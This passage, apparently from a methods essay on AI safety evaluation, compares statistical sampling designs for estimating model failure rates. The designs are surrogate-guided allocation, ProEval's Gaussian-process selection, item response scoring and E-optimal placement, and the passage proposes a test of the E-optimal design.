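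This method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels (22.9% on average) than random sampling to reach the same precision. In a separate comparison on one benchmark, Liu and colleagues measured how much of the gain came from the allocation. The squared errors below are averages over five budgets and are shown as percentages of the error with random sampling.

| Labels per group | Squared error (random sampling = 100) |
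|---|---|
| Equal | 90.9 |
| Proportional to group size | 91.4 |
| Approximate Neyman | 83.7 |
| Neyman with the true standard deviations | 82.8 |

Even with perfect knowledge of the noise in each group, Neyman allocation would have reduced the squared error by only about 17%. The approximate version achieved nearly all of that reduction, so better guesses at the noise would hardly help, though better groups might. The method also saves only on labels, because the small model still has to answer every question in the pool ten times, or about 120,000 answers for the largest benchmark. That extra work makes sense if experts grade the responses, but not if a cheap model does.

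These methods could still help estimate a failure-rate surface, without conflicting with E-optimal placement, if the evaluator used them within each support point. The design would set how many conversations to run with, say, a certain user and nine turns, and a surrogate would help choose the false claims. In the earlier example, a quarter of claims succeed 40% of the time and the rest never do, so 100 randomly chosen claims gave a standard error of 3.0 percentage points. With a surrogate that perfectly identified the susceptible quarter, the evaluator could run all 100 tests on those claims, multiply the result by a quarter and get a standard error of 1.2 points. Real surrogates are much less reliable, as the 17% suggests.

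### Borrowing results from other models

*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger savings. The system, from Google DeepMind, fits a Gaussian process to other models' past results and uses it to predict a new model's score on every question. It then picks the question whose answer would most reduce the uncertainty in the average score. This is a c-optimal design for that average, built one question at a time. On four benchmarks, competing methods needed 8 to 65 times as many questions to come within one percentage point of the true error rate.

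Much of that saving comes from data the evaluator already has. In the most successful version, other models had answered every question in the benchmark, and the system often needed only one or two answers from the new model. Including unsuitable models among these source models could raise the error up to a hundredfold.

Huang and colleagues also ran their system with randomly chosen questions, which separates the effect of using past data from the effect of choosing questions. The table shows their results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged over nine benchmarks, with 1% of the questions asked. For comparison, the plain average of a random sample was off by 6.7 percentage points.

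| What the predictions are based on | Error with random questions | Error with chosen questions | Benchmarks where choosing helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other models' results on the same questions | 2.7 | 1.5 | 7 of 9 |
| Text embeddings of the questions | 9.2 | 10.6 | 4 of 9 |
| Embeddings tuned on past results | 5.6 | 7.3 | 5 of 9 |

Choosing questions by design helped when the choice was based on other models' results on them. When it was based on the questions' features instead, it did slightly worse on average than random sampling. The figures for chosen questions come from single runs with one model, so the differences in the last two rows may be noise. Still, the second result is not encouraging for an evaluator who writes new prompts and has only their features to choose by.

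A likely explanation is that the features predicted failures poorly. The system chooses questions to minimise the variance that its model calculates, and if that model is wrong, the calculated variance is a poor guide to the actual error. An E-optimal design for a quadratic surface can fail in the same way. A few interpretable features, such as the user's confidence, might predict failures better than a general-purpose embedding, but an evaluator would have to check that.

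### A single safety score

Educational tests often use another kind of adaptive selection, which an evaluator could apply to safety benchmarks. It assumes that each model has one safety score s and each prompt has a difficulty d, and that the log-odds of failure are a(d − s), where a describes how sharply the prompt separates safe models from unsafe ones. The Fisher information about s from one outcome, which is the one-coefficient version of the information matrix, is then a²r(1 − r), where r is the failure rate. After each response, the evaluator updates the estimate of s and picks the remaining prompt that would give the most information about s.

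If a is the same for all prompts, this means picking prompts on which the model is expected to fail about half the time. With a = 1, estimating the score with a standard error of 0.3 takes about 44 prompts with a failure rate of 50%, but about 570 with a failure rate of 2%. However, the evaluator needs reliable estimates of prompt difficulty from earlier models, and a benchmark may have few prompts on which a well-behaved model fails half the time.

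With only one unknown coefficient, no combination of coefficients can be estimated worse than another, so the E-, D- and c-criteria all lead to the same design. Good results with this method would therefore not be evidence about E-optimality. The method is also poorly suited to mapping how the failure rate varies with prompt features. Two models can have the same score when one fails with hesitant users and the other with confident users, and choosing only prompts near a 50% failure rate would leave most of the design region untested.

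### How to test E-optimality directly

The robot study is a good template because its researchers collected data for the full surface before comparing the allocations. An evaluator could do the same with the running example. Nine levels of confidence and one to nine turns make 81 combinations. With 1,000 different conversations for each, the evaluator would have 81,000 graded outcomes, less than a tenth of the number of trials Ping and colleagues ran.

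For each allocation, the evaluator would then draw 1,000 outcomes from the bank in those proportions, fit the same quadratic, and repeat this a few thousand times. The E-optimal design takes 400 conversations from the centre. The draws should be with replacement, because drawing 400 of 1,000 without replacement would make the design's estimate at the centre look more precise than it would be with new conversations.

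Four allocations would cover the main comparisons. The table shows the theory's predictions for them, assuming constant noise and a quadratic surface. The first column of figures is per prompt and per unit of noise variance. The second is for a noise variance of 0.09, which corresponds to a failure rate of 10%.

| Allocation | Variance of the worst-estimated combination | Typical standard error over the 81 combinations (percentage points) |
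|---|---|---|
| E-optimal | 5.0 | 2.14 |
| Same nine support points, equal shares | 9.0 | 1.99 |
| D-optimal | 10.1 | 2.08 |
| Random over all 81 combinations | 10.4 | 2.32 |

The E-optimal design should halve the variance of the worst-estimated combination compared with random sampling. Its advantage on the map is only about 8%, and equal shares on the same nine points should do better there. The test needs the equal-shares arm because, without it, beating random sampling might seem to support E-optimality when it only supports using the extremes and the middle of each scale.

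If the surface were exactly quadratic, the experiment would have little point, because the first column would follow from algebra. We don't yet know whether the design's advantage holds on real surfaces, where bias may outweigh it. The evaluator should therefore decide in advance to compare total errors, including bias, for the coefficients, the map and the failure rate at the worst corner. For the coefficients, the natural target is the quadratic that best fits the whole bank. Random sampling has almost no bias for that target, so using it would make the comparison fair.

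The test should include at least two models, one that rarely fails and one whose failure rate peaks at medium confidence, as gpt-5-mini's reversals did. It should fit the quadratic to both the failure rate and the log-odds. A fifth arm could use the mix of 800 E-optimal and 200 evenly spread prompts to measure how often the evenly spread ones reveal a failure on real surfaces.
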